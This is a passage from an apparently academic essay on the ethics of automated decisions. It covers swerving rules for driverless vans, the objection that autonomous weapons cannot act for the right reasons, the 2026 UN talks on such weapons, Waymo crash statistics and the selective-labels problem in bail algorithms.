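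We can apply the same reasoning to the van with invented figures. A company runs 100,000 vans in a city of a million people, and each van has a 0.01 percent chance of ever being in a situation where it will kill five people if it brakes in its lane and one if it swerves. The company should expect about ten such situations, with 50 deaths if the vans brake and ten if they swerve. If everyone in the city is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, the swerving rule reduces each person's risk of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000. The company could offer this to everyone as a reason for the rule.

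But people use the street in different ways. Suppose 10,000 market traders spend their days on the pavement, never cross in front of the vans, and make up half of the people whom swerving vans would kill.

| Rule | Expected deaths | Risk to each trader | Risk to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 50 | None | 1 in 19,800 |
| Swerve | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 198,000 |

The swerving rule still saves 40 lives, but the company cannot tell the traders that the rule makes them safer. The company could put barriers around the stalls or slow the vans near markets. Otherwise it has to say that the traders must bear the risk for other people's sake, and constraints are supposed to protect people from this kind of demand.

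Francis and Karhu's further argument about the medical robot does not carry over to the van. They imagine giving each patient a separate drug that affects nobody else. Giving one patient his drug is then like performing dangerous surgery on someone whose cancer would probably kill him. If it is permissible to give each drug, it is permissible to give all three, which has the same result as giving the shared drug. But a swerve can't be divided into separate treatments, because the van can miss the five only by going where the other person is standing.

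### Whether rarity weakens a constraint

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves suggest another way to defend the designer. As Francis and Karhu explain it, our reasons to provide a benefit may weaken in proportion to the benefit's probability, while a constraint against imposing a harm does not weaken in proportion to the harm's probability. It could then be wrong to kill someone to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 percent risk of death on someone for a 0.01 percent chance of curing a billion headaches.

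To see how this might work for the van, suppose the benefit of sparing five people has a weight of 5 and the constraint against killing one has a weight of 100. Let *p* be the probability that the van ever has to choose. If both weights shrink in proportion to *p*, the constraint always outweighs the benefit, because 100*p* is greater than 5*p*. If the constraint instead shrinks with the square of *p*, the designer may program the van to swerve when 5*p* > 100*p*². This requires *p* to be below 5 percent, and a probability of 0.01 percent is far below that.

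Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming should differ in structure from reasons to benefit. They also object that a manufacturer programs many vehicles. If it sells 100,000, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of ever encountering the situation, the probability that none of them does is about 0.9999^100,000, or 0.0045 percent. The van company can be almost certain that its rule will kill someone, so the rarity of such cases does not justify ignoring the constraint.

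Oddly, someone who programmed only her own van could then install the swerving rule, while a company could not install the same rule in its whole fleet. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls a related difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent decides as a proxy for a human, but it may be unclear which human. The small probability seems to be the relevant one if the van decides for a single owner, but the near-certainty seems relevant if it decides for the company. Since the company writes one rule for all its vans, it can hardly claim to be considering each van alone.

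### The rights of the person on the pavement

A critic might say that the victim has a right not to be run over, whether or not a moral agent is driving. Thomson argued in *The Realm of Rights* that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint, and so cannot violate a right.

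Even if Thomson is correct, it does not follow that the van should stay in its lane. The five people in the road have the same right as the person on the pavement. If a van violates someone's right whenever it runs them over, it violates five rights by braking and only one by swerving, so a right of this kind strengthens the case for swerving.

To protect the person on the pavement, the critic needs a rule about what some agent may do to her. The obvious agents are the people who designed and deployed the van. Her right is then a claim against them, and the van's lack of duties does not weaken it. This would also explain why she might have a complaint that the hiker under the rockfall does not.

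### Whether delegation is a way to escape constraints

If constraints apply to people but not to machines, someone who wants to break a constraint might build a machine to do it. The philosopher Johann Frick tries to rule this out with his Decomposition Test. One divides a procedure into causal stages and asks whether the action at each stage is justifiable to everyone at that time, even if a programmed machine performs it. If any action is not, it is wrong to adopt the procedure. The swerving rule fails this test if we assume that a driver may not swerve.

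Frick imagines 100 children with paraplegia. A doctor can start an automatic process that selects ten of them by lottery, kills them in medical experiments, and uses the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks this would be wrong even if it were in every child's interest before the lottery. But he thinks it would be permissible to give each child a pill with a 90 percent chance of a cure and a 10 percent chance of death. The cases differ, he argues, because only the automatic process includes a stage at which a machine does something unjustifiable to ten particular children.

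Francis and Karhu answer that a machine's behaviour is neither justified nor unjustified, and that only the choice to start it needs defending. They also change the example so that the doctor presses a button that kills ten children at random, then experiments on their bodies, and none of the children objects to the experiments. No stage harms identified children for the sake of others, but pressing the button seems just as bad as starting the automatic process. If both are wrong, it may be because killing children in order to use their bodies is especially wrong.

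This is a good objection to Frick's test, but it does not free the doctor from the constraint, because starting the process is a human act and may itself be wrong. Delegation changes when someone has to justify herself, and so what she knows when she does. People could abuse this, but a company that could easily find out that its vans would hit market traders should not be able to make the swerving rule permissible by choosing not to check.

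Another problem arises if people can intervene later. Suppose an employee can override the vans remotely and sees one about to swerve towards a particular woman. If it would be wrong to steer a van at her, the employee apparently ought to cancel a rule that the company was right to install. Francis and Karhu suggest restricting their claim to machines that nobody can override. This restriction is awkward because it gives companies a reason to remove controls that people might need when a van malfunctions.

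They also suggest that a fair policy can make it permissible to let the machine carry on. They compare it to dividing resources among ten people. An equal division gives everyone 10 units, while an unequal one gives eight people 12 units each and two people 5 each. A fair lottery for places in the unequal division gives each person an expected 10.6 units. After the draw, the resources could still be divided equally, but it seems right to respect the result. The employee might similarly be right to let the van swerve, though this reasoning would not cover the case of the traders, who never had an equal chance.

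### Speed limits, aspirin and ambulances

We already accept policies that we know will kill people. A city that raises a speed limit to shorten journeys can expect some additional deaths. In Francis and Karhu's example, the traffic that delivers aspirin for minor pains is bound to kill at least a few people, but hardly anyone thinks the deliveries should stop. Yet most people would also rather prevent one death than any number of headaches.

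According to what Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the Principle of Full Information, if someone knows that she would be right to rank two options in a certain way whatever the facts turned out to be, she should rank them that way now. In this example, the company knows that swerving would be wrong whoever was on the pavement, so according to the principle it should reject the swerving rule. But anyone who thinks that one death outweighs any number of headaches would have to stop the aspirin deliveries for the same reason. Francis and Karhu think it more plausible that identified deaths outweigh any number of headaches while statistical deaths do not.

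The swerving rule directs the van at someone whenever it has to choose, whereas a speed limit does not direct a vehicle at anyone. So accepting a few deaths from aspirin may not justify accepting the swerving rule, even if the rule reduces deaths from 50 to 10. Francis and Karhu also mention a community that installs an automatic braking system in its ambulances. The system makes it impossible to avoid running over a pedestrian if stopping would kill a larger number of patients on board. This seems wrong, even though it could be in everyone's interest beforehand.

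Like the ambulance, the van kills one person to spare others. However, the ambulance's patients would otherwise die of injury or illness, while the van itself would kill the five people in the road. The van company chooses how many people its own vans will kill, and it can reasonably prefer the lower number if the rule reduces everyone's risk. This is a much better defence than the claim that the van is free of constraints, but it fails in the city with the market traders.

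The company also has options the van lacks. By the time the van detects the five people, it can only brake or swerve. Months earlier, the company could have limited the van's speed on bends so that it could always stop within the distance it could see. If slower vans would save all six people at little cost, the company cannot defend the swerving rule merely by showing that it kills fewer people than braking in lane. So the constraints that matter to premise 3 apply to the company's earlier choices as well as to the rule it gives the van.

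Constraints on the deployer do not always favor keeping people in charge. Suppose it is wrong to jail a harmless defendant to protect others. A court that adopts the bail program knowing it will jail some harmless people cannot excuse itself by saying the program made the decision. But a court that leaves bail to its judges also knows they will jail some harmless people, and probably more if the judges are less accurate. The constraint counts against jailing people on a prediction, whether a judge or a program makes it, so it gives the court no reason to prefer the judges.

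## Whether it matters that a decision is made for the right reasons

A killing can seem wrong because of the killer's reasons, even if it breaks no constraint. Suppose a soldier shoots an enemy who is about to attack a village. The laws of war allow the shot, and it saves the villagers. But if he fired because he enjoys killing, many people would think something was wrong with what he did. A machine in his place would not enjoy killing, but it would not care about the villagers either. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that machines' inability to act for the right reasons counts against letting them decide whom to kill, even when they choose the right targets.

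An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target after someone activates it, without anyone having to approve the strike, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The person who activates it may not know precisely whom it will hit, or when and where. Blog of the APA's *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022) divides combat into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and points out that machines already do much of this work. Often a person decides only whom to target.

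### The racist and the sociopath

Purves and colleagues start from just war theory, which concerns when a war is just and how to fight it justly. The theory traditionally requires right intention. A government that repels an invasion only as a pretext for seizing its neighbour's oil has a just cause but does not act on it. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement from governments to individual soldiers, and claim that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must make them for the right reasons.

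In one of their cases, a racist soldier hates an ethnic group, and an army drawn mostly from that group invades his country. He enlists and kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, but he never targets civilians or uses excessive force. In their other case, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a sociopathic soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would cause someone as a reason not to do it. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he also keeps to the rules.

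Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war if an equally effective soldier with better motives were available. Purves and colleagues think that autonomous weapons resemble the sociopath, since they too would kill without recognizing that the victim's death is bad. In outline, they argue:

1. Whatever decides matters of life and death ought to decide them for the right moral reasons.
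2. Autonomous weapons decide whom to kill.
3. Autonomous weapons cannot act for moral reasons.
4. So there is a moral reason not to deploy them, even if they make the same decisions as good soldiers.

This argument does not predict that machines will choose worse targets, unlike the claim that nobody can codify moral judgment, which Purves and colleagues also defend. Semler's account of agency without feeling gives some reason to doubt step 3 about future machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that engineers would want a military robot to respond appropriately when people blame it for a mistake, and such a robot would look less like the sociopath. But step 3 is plausible for weapons that armies could build now.

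Purves and colleagues offer only a pro tanto reason against deploying autonomous weapons, and say that they are not arguing for an absolute prohibition. They accept that this reason could be outweighed if the weapons were significantly morally better than human soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls their argument unsound, but describes it as an attempt to show that deploying the weapons is impermissible, which is a stronger conclusion than the one they draw.

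### Moral worth

Purves and colleagues note that one can restate their objection using the philosopher Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an act is morally worthy when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose two lifeguards each rescue a drowning child, one because the child would otherwise die and the other because a television crew is filming. Both do the right thing, but only the first rescue is morally worthy. The restated objection is that an autonomous weapon can never do anything morally worthy.

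The restatement makes the objection easier to accept, but also weaker. If an act can be right without being morally worthy, so can an attack by a machine. The child's parents would want the vain lifeguard to attempt the rescue, and if they had to choose between the two, they would surely choose whoever was more likely to reach the child in time.

Elsewhere in the paper, Purves and colleagues defend the stronger view that nobody acts rightly without the right intention. They borrow an example in which a man gives Mary flowers, which is generous if he wants to cheer her up but spiteful if he only wants to make her boyfriend jealous. His purpose changes what kind of act it is. This seems true of gifts, which people value partly as signs of what the giver feels. It is less clearly true of an attack, since the enemy soldier loses his life and the villagers are just as safe whatever the attacker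 felt.

Dombrovszki doubts that soldiers need the right intention. Commanders give the orders and are responsible for them, so it may be enough for the commanders to have it. In reply to a similar objection, Purves and colleagues say that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she is on duty. We do, but if she arrests a burglar out of spite, the arrest should still stand.

### Scanlon on reasons and permissibility

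The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a more general reason to doubt the stronger view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he argues that an agent's reasons usually do not determine whether an act is permissible. Someone who wonders whether she may do something has to consider the facts for and against it, not her own motives. For example, a commander who asks whether his gunners may shell an ammunition depot needs to know whether it is a depot and how many people live nearby. It would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on whether the gunners hate the enemy, although their hatred does affect what we should think of them.

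Scanlon allows that someone's reasons can matter in exceptional cases, either because they indicate what else he is likely to do or because of what his act expresses to other people. The racist soldier may fall under both exceptions. An army would have good grounds to fear that he will mistreat prisoners when nobody is watching. The example rules this out, but the fear is hard to put aside when we imagine him. His government may also seem to share his contempt, especially in another version of the case, where Purves and colleagues imagine a state that deploys racists as a matter of policy.

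A person can think it would be wrong to send the racist soldier without thinking that his reasons alone make each of his killings wrong.

### Whether having no motive is as bad as having a bad one

Unlike the racist soldier, who is immoral, an autonomous weapon is amoral and has no contempt to express. The objection therefore has to rest mainly on the comparison with the sociopath.

The comparison with a sociopath is also imperfect. A person who is unmoved by suffering lacks something that people normally have, but a weapon that is unmoved is not defective in this way. Dombrovszki adds that armies want weapons without a moral sense so that the weapons will follow directions precisely. Purves and colleagues could answer that wanting such weapons makes things worse. They accept that a few sociopaths will end up in any army, but think it quite different to adopt a policy of sending large numbers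 of them to fight.

Nobody objects to a bullet on the grounds that it has no reasons. Purves and colleagues can explain this, since a bullet does not choose whom to kill. An ordinary landmine does not choose either and kills whoever steps on it, but an autonomous mine might recognize children and spare them. Purves and colleagues concede that their objection applies only to the autonomous mine. They add that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement, which we must weigh against the objection. Still, it is odd that giving a mine the ability to spare children should create a new moral objection to it.

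In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, MacIntosh (2014) describes a case in which choosing the victims seems to make a killing worse. Someone has to stop a small group of people in a room to save a much larger number. He could throw in a grenade, or he could move around the room at superhuman speed, pushing shrapnel into one person after another and deciding who will die and who will only be maimed. The casualties are the same, but MacIntosh thinks the grenade is less bad, because there is no good reason to pick one victim over another.

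He would reverse this judgment if one person in the room were a psychopath and another were unlikely to harm anyone in future, because it would then be better to choose carefully. This suggests that deciding for reasons is valuable when there are relevant differences. A machine that detected those differences would provide much of the same benefit, and MacIntosh concludes that getting the decision right matters more than what makes it.

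*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers. Ordinary soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may not, whereas the weapons cannot act for the wrong ones. The paper concludes that deploying the weapons is morally preferable, and that preferring human troops solely because of the reasons they act on would make sense only if the troops were ideal.

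Whether this follows depends on how bad it is to act for no moral reason. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks, 800 for the right reasons, 100 out of habit and 100 out of hatred. An automated weapon makes the same 1,000 attacks for no moral reason. Using it eliminates the hatred behind 100 attacks but also the right reasons behind 800. If we consider only reasons, the weapon is better only if an attack made out of hatred is more than nine times as bad as an attack made for no moral reason. Someone could believe that, but the fact that soldiers are imperfect isn't enough to show it.

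### Driverless cars

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also condemn driverless cars. Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car cannot act for moral reasons, and it may have to choose who dies if it cannot stop in time. They think the objection applies less strongly to cars because people build them to make travel safer, not to kill, and because a car will rarely face a life-or-death choice, while a weapon will face such choices all the time.

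The appeal to purpose is hard to maintain. A car has no purposes, so the purpose must belong to the people who build it. If their wish to save lives helps excuse a car that acts for no reasons, then a government's wish to protect its citizens should help excuse an autonomous weapon. Dombrovszki similarly argues that the point of using autonomous weapons in a just war would be to protect innocent people and reach peace sooner.

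Frequency is a matter of degree, and Dombrovszki complains that Purves and colleagues do not say how many lethal decisions a machine may make. He also thinks the difference in frequency is smaller than it looks, because enemy combatants are legitimate targets and only accidental killings of civilians should count. This second point fails as a reply because the objection is supposed to apply to the sociopathic soldier, who kills only legitimate targets.

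The number of decisions also depends on whether one counts single machines or whole fleets, as with the driverless vans. A weapon that an army keeps in reserve may never have to make a lethal decision. The objection applies less often when such decisions are rare, but when a car does select a victim, its lack of reasons seems no less troubling than a weapon's.

For some civilian systems, too, the answer depends on whether we judge by purpose or frequency. A court would adopt the bail program for a peaceful purpose, but the program would decide whether someone goes to jail in every case it handled. If the objection covers liberty as well as life, it applies to all 10,000 decisions the program would make each year.

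Purves and colleagues anticipate that the distinction between autonomous weapons and autonomous cars might fail. In that case, they would hold any artificial intelligence that makes morally serious decisions to a high standard, and they find it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the aim of condemning the weapons without condemning the cars.

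### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers. As Schieman explains, Arkin's robots would not feel the anger, fear or frustration that can lead soldiers to make mistakes, and engineers could program them to act more conservatively. A robot could wait to see who comes out from behind a door, where a frightened soldier may shoot at a movement because waiting could get him killed.

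Arkin requires only that automated systems perform better than the average soldier. His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office during the Iraq War. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, soldiers admitted to many war crimes, saw others that went unreported, and often did not know what counts as a war crime.

The survey shows how much room there is for improvement, but it cannot show that a robot would do better. A robot that never gets angry may still mistake a farmer's rake for a rifle. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, best known for arguing that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such a weapon's crimes, accepts part of Arkin's case. In *Robots and respect*, he thinks that using the weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds nothing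 in the criticisms he reviews to show that the weapons could never distinguish legitimate targets, or that every limited use would be wrong.

Calmer fighters might also prevent fewer deaths than Arkin hopes. An opponent of the weapons, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that military strategy, not rogue combatants, causes most unlawful deaths. If a general orders the bombing of a crowded district, a robot that carries out the order without anger does not help the people who live there. A better strategy would help them, and it would not require robots.

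A machine's lack of feeling could still benefit the people who would otherwise have to kill. MacIntosh imagines a justified killing that would leave a human soldier suicidal, or so hardened that she would be more likely to do evil later. He thinks it would be better for a machine to do the killing. Purves and colleagues grant that neither a machine nor a sociopath would suffer this way, but they respond that society should take more care to recruit soldiers who can bear such decisions.

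### How many lives would outweigh the objection

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) gives an example that helps to weigh the objection. A soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and often misreads the facts, so he selects an inappropriate target 20 percent of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons selects an inappropriate target only 5 percent of the time. Purves and colleagues concede that machines might make fewer mistakes both about the facts and in carrying out a decision.

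Suppose the soldiers and the machine each carry out 1,000 attacks, and each attack kills one person. The soldiers kill 200 people wrongfully, and the machine kills 50. Let *r* be how bad it is for an attack to lack any moral reason, as a fraction of how bad a wrongful death is. If the soldiers always act for the right reasons, their attacks are as bad as 200 wrongful deaths, and the machine's are as bad as 50 + 1,000*r*. The machine is better when *r* is below 0.15. Someone who would still send the soldiers must think that an attack's lack of moral reasons is at least 15 percent as bad as a wrongful death.

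Real soldiers have mixed motives. Suppose again that 100 of their attacks come from habit and 100 from hatred, and that hatred is three times as bad as having no moral reason. Their total becomes 200 + 400*r*, which makes the machine easier to justify.

| Wrongful deaths with the machine, per 1,000 attacks | Machine better than ideal soldiers if *r* is below | Machine better than soldiers with mixed motives if *r* is below |
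|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 180 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 200 | Never better | Never better |

The row with 180 deaths shows a 10 percent reduction, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute article considers as a possible reason to abandon a ban. Even someone who thought *r* was only 0.05 would keep the soldiers in that case, but would switch to the machine if it wrongly killed 50 or 100 people instead of 180.

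Purves and colleagues do not give any way to work out *r*. They require the weapons to be "significantly" better without saying how much. Their example of the two soldiers does not help to estimate *r*, because the soldiers are equally effective. Someone choosing between two equally safe cars can prefer the blue one without being willing to give up any safety for the colour. In the same way, we might prefer a decent soldier to an equally effective sociopath even if *r* were tiny.

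Learning more would require cases in which the sociopath is more accurate than the decent soldier. Suppose the decent soldier would wrongly kill 200 people in 1,000 attacks. Someone who would send the sociopath instead if he wrongly killed 199 puts *r* below 0.001, while someone who would refuse until the number fell to 100 puts it at about 0.1. People would probably disagree, but their answers would show how much weight they give the objection, which the original cases leave open.

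Two of the three philosophers later tried to base the objection on something else. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins appeal to a "martial contract" between human combatants. Roughly, soldiers give up their protection against attack, but only to other human beings. The soldier whom the machine targets can then complain that his human enemies have failed to give him what they owe him. This complaint might be harder to outweigh, since saving other people does not obviously remove their obligation to him.

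### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but have not agreed on a protocol for them. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons. A News explains that this law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These rules govern an attacker's conduct rather than motives, so the sociopathic soldier could follow all of them.

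On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report. The experts listed elements for a possible international instrument but left its legal form open. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch then asked states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

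The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a weaker plan. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

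Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

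The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people is closest to what Purves and colleagues would support, because it would apply no matter how accurate the weapon was. But the Red Cross also stresses that it is hard to predict and limit what these weapons do, and better engineering might make that easier without enabling a weapon to act for moral reasons.

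Any new protocol would need the consent of all 128 parties to the treaty, so a single government could block it. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials therefore think states should be ready to consider negotiating outside the UN framework.

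## What comparisons of outcomes have found in driving and bail

The figures so far for the bail court, the benefits office and the van company were invented. Premise 2 of the argument from better outcomes is that a system's outcomes are better than those of the people it would replace, and testing it requires real figures. Two good sources are driverless taxis, which have now covered hundreds of millions of miles, and bail, where courts keep records on hundreds of thousands of defendants.

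### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95 percent.

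These figures imply that the taxis had about three crashes. The reduction was 55 crashes, or 94.82 percent before rounding, so the expected number was 55 / 0.9482, or about 58. The rates for each city suggest that one of the three crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

Three crashes is a small enough number that luck could have made it one or six. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying number is about 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 crashes would be 85 percent fewer than 58, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

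The result depends just as much on the 58. Waymo's researchers estimate it from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where the taxis operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, the researchers weight each part of a city by how much the taxis drive there. If the taxis did half their miles downtown, the downtown crash rate would get half the weight in the benchmark.

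The driving comparisons count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A driverless taxi that crashes once every 100 miles has the same crash rate as these drivers, but its rate would look twice as high if it were compared with one crash per 200 miles.

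People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and raises its human benchmark for crashes with any injury to account for this. It does not adjust the benchmark for serious injuries, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo counts deaths among serious crashes but does not yet compare them separately, because it says the taxis have not driven far enough for a meaningful result. A rough calculation supports this. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, count 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the urban areas where Waymo operated, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If the taxis were twice as safe and had three, the difference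 could still be luck, since average drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance. The real expected number is probably below six because the taxis mostly use slower roads, which makes a difference in safety even harder to detect.

### Independent checks

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes two of the peer-reviewed papers in which Waymo's researchers tested their method over fewer miles. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, the taxis' rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent below the human rate. In the second, which covered 56.7 million miles, the researchers divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 2026 figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with the 404 predicted from the benchmark. Peer reviewers have examined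 the method but not these newer figures.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, used a different method. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this because companies had to report even trivial contact to federal regulators, while people often tell nobody about a dented bumper, so the official records were not comparable. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

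In the table, the rows for 271 million miles use Waymo's figures, and the others come from Teoh and colleagues.

| Type of crash | Miles driven by Waymo | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any injury, if police-reportable | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
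| All police-reportable crashes | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| All police-reportable crashes, San Francisco only | 16 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments by looking at how often the records mentioned police involvement. They found it in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked yes, 42 percent of those marked maybe and 16 percent of those marked no. They conclude that their estimate, if anything, counts too many crashes against the automated cars. This is doubtful, because the crashes marked no were by far the largest group. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, not 64, and the reduction would be about 59 percent. But police may be more likely to come when a car has no driver, and a 59 percent reduction is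 still large.

Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on the benchmark used. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at about 1.3. Waymo's figure includes a correction for unreported crashes, without which it would be about 4.6. Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap, because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its taxis use.

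Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, since the question is what people would have done on those streets. But it also makes the taxis look better, and the company does the weighting itself, though it publishes the data so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues use a much lower benchmark and still find about 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

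Critics want more evaluations by outsiders, according to Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times. They complain that much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies done with its partners. The complaint partly applies even to the IIHS study, because Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies.

The companies' crash descriptions can mislead. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched indicated that the automated car did the striking, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang thinks the model's answers reflected the companies' way of telling the story. Using the contact data, Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as they were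 hit from behind. Human drivers do both equally often. So the companies' wording does not seem to explain why automated cars so rarely run into others.

Teoh and colleagues report that in 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's taxis have had 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than the benchmark predicts, but we can't infer from this whether a careful person would have avoided that child. Investigators can try to find out by examining the crash itself.

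### Empty cars and extra trips

Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang compared crashes across all the companies that operate automated cars and found that someone was hurt in 66 percent of the crashes with human drivers and 28 percent of those with driverless cars. When the driverless car was carrying passengers, someone was hurt in 44 percent of crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between 66 and 28 percent.

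This matters more for judging whether the taxis drive well than for premise 2, which is about outcomes, because a person who isn't in a crash is unhurt whatever the reason. Waymo also points out that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by 82 percent, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

A more serious problem is that a rate per mile does not show what would have happened without the taxis. Some passengers would have driven, but others would have taken a train or stayed at home. If the taxis have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 taxi miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. The service therefore reduces injury crashes if more than 18 of every 100 taxi miles replace human driving, and increases them if fewer do. Waymo instead argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its service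 led to more crashes, which it considers unrealistic, but that is not quite the right test. The share of taxi miles that replace human driving is probably well above 18 percent, since people mostly take taxis in place of other car journeys, but crash records alone cannot show this.

### Selective labels

A taxi company can record the outcome of every trip, but a bail court sees outcomes only for the defendants its judges release. Researchers call this missing data the selective labels problem, because "labels" are the known outcomes used to train a program.

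Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60, and 12 of them, or 20 percent, fail to come back to court. She jails the other 40. A program that uses only the paperwork will predict that 8 of those 40 would have failed to come back. But perhaps the judge jailed them because they told her they meant to leave town, and 20 of them would have done so. The program might then recommend releasing them and appear to have a better record than hers, and the court's files would contain no evidence to the contrary.

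The problem arises only when the program would release someone whom the judge jailed, because researchers then have to guess what he would have done. If the program would jail someone whom the judge released, the files show what he did while free, so researchers know what jailing him would have prevented. Kleinberg and colleagues designed their main test to avoid having to guess.

Kleinberg and colleagues used records from New York City, where the judge who hears a case is mostly whoever is working that day. Judges at the same courthouse therefore see similar defendants, but some are much more lenient than others. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next released about 76.3 percent.

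The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and whose behaviour after release was therefore known. Their algorithm then selected the riskiest of these defendants for jail until the release rate fell to that of a stricter group of judges. Both groups of judges had seen similar defendants, so the researchers could compare the algorithm's choices with those of the stricter judges.

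The stricter judges jailed an extra 6.6 percent of all defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. The algorithm would have reduced them by 20.1 percent if it had jailed the same number of extra people, or matched the judges' reduction by jailing only an extra 2.8 percent of defendants. The judges could have chosen all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

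The test assumes that the most lenient judges are not unusually good at identifying who is safe to release. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest, and some of the algorithm's apparent advantage would come from the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for evidence of such skill and concluded that it does not explain their results.

### The simulated gains

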